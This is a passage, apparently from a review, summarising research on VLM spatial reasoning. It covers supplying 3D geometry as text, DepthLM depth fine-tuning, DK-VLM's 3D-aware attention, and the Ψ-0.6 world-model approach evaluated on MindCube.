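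Geometry can also help without any change to the VLM. In *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 68.6 per cent on 800 VSI-Bench questions from video alone and 94.8 per cent when the prompt also listed the objects' true positions and sizes. The model could use the geometry when it was given as text, so most of its errors came from failing to extract it from the video. Positions are enough even for the relative-direction questions, because those don't depend on any object's heading.

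An ordinary VLM can also learn to extract some geometry itself. *DepthLM* reports that fine-tuning with text answers and sparse depth labels made a standard VLM as accurate as specialist depth models. The method marks the queried pixel on the image and adjusts for differences between cameras, but it adds no components designed for the task, so the standard architecture was not the obstacle to estimating depth.

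Some newer systems change both the architecture and the training. *DK-VLM* (2026) puts 3D positions and camera movement directly into the attention calculation. It also reorganises existing training answers into chains that change the reference frame one step at a time. Its ablations indicate that the two changes complement each other, and the eight-billion-parameter version had the highest average score across six spatial benchmarks among the methods compared.

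*Ψ-0.6* (2026) starts from a visual world model and then adds language. A single transformer handles images, camera poses, depth and text as one sequence, so it can estimate a camera movement, generate the new view and use that view to answer the question. On MindCube, it outperformed the open general and spatial models it was compared with. The result is promising for viewpoint, but the architecture, training objective and data all differ from those of an ordinary VLM, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the improvement.
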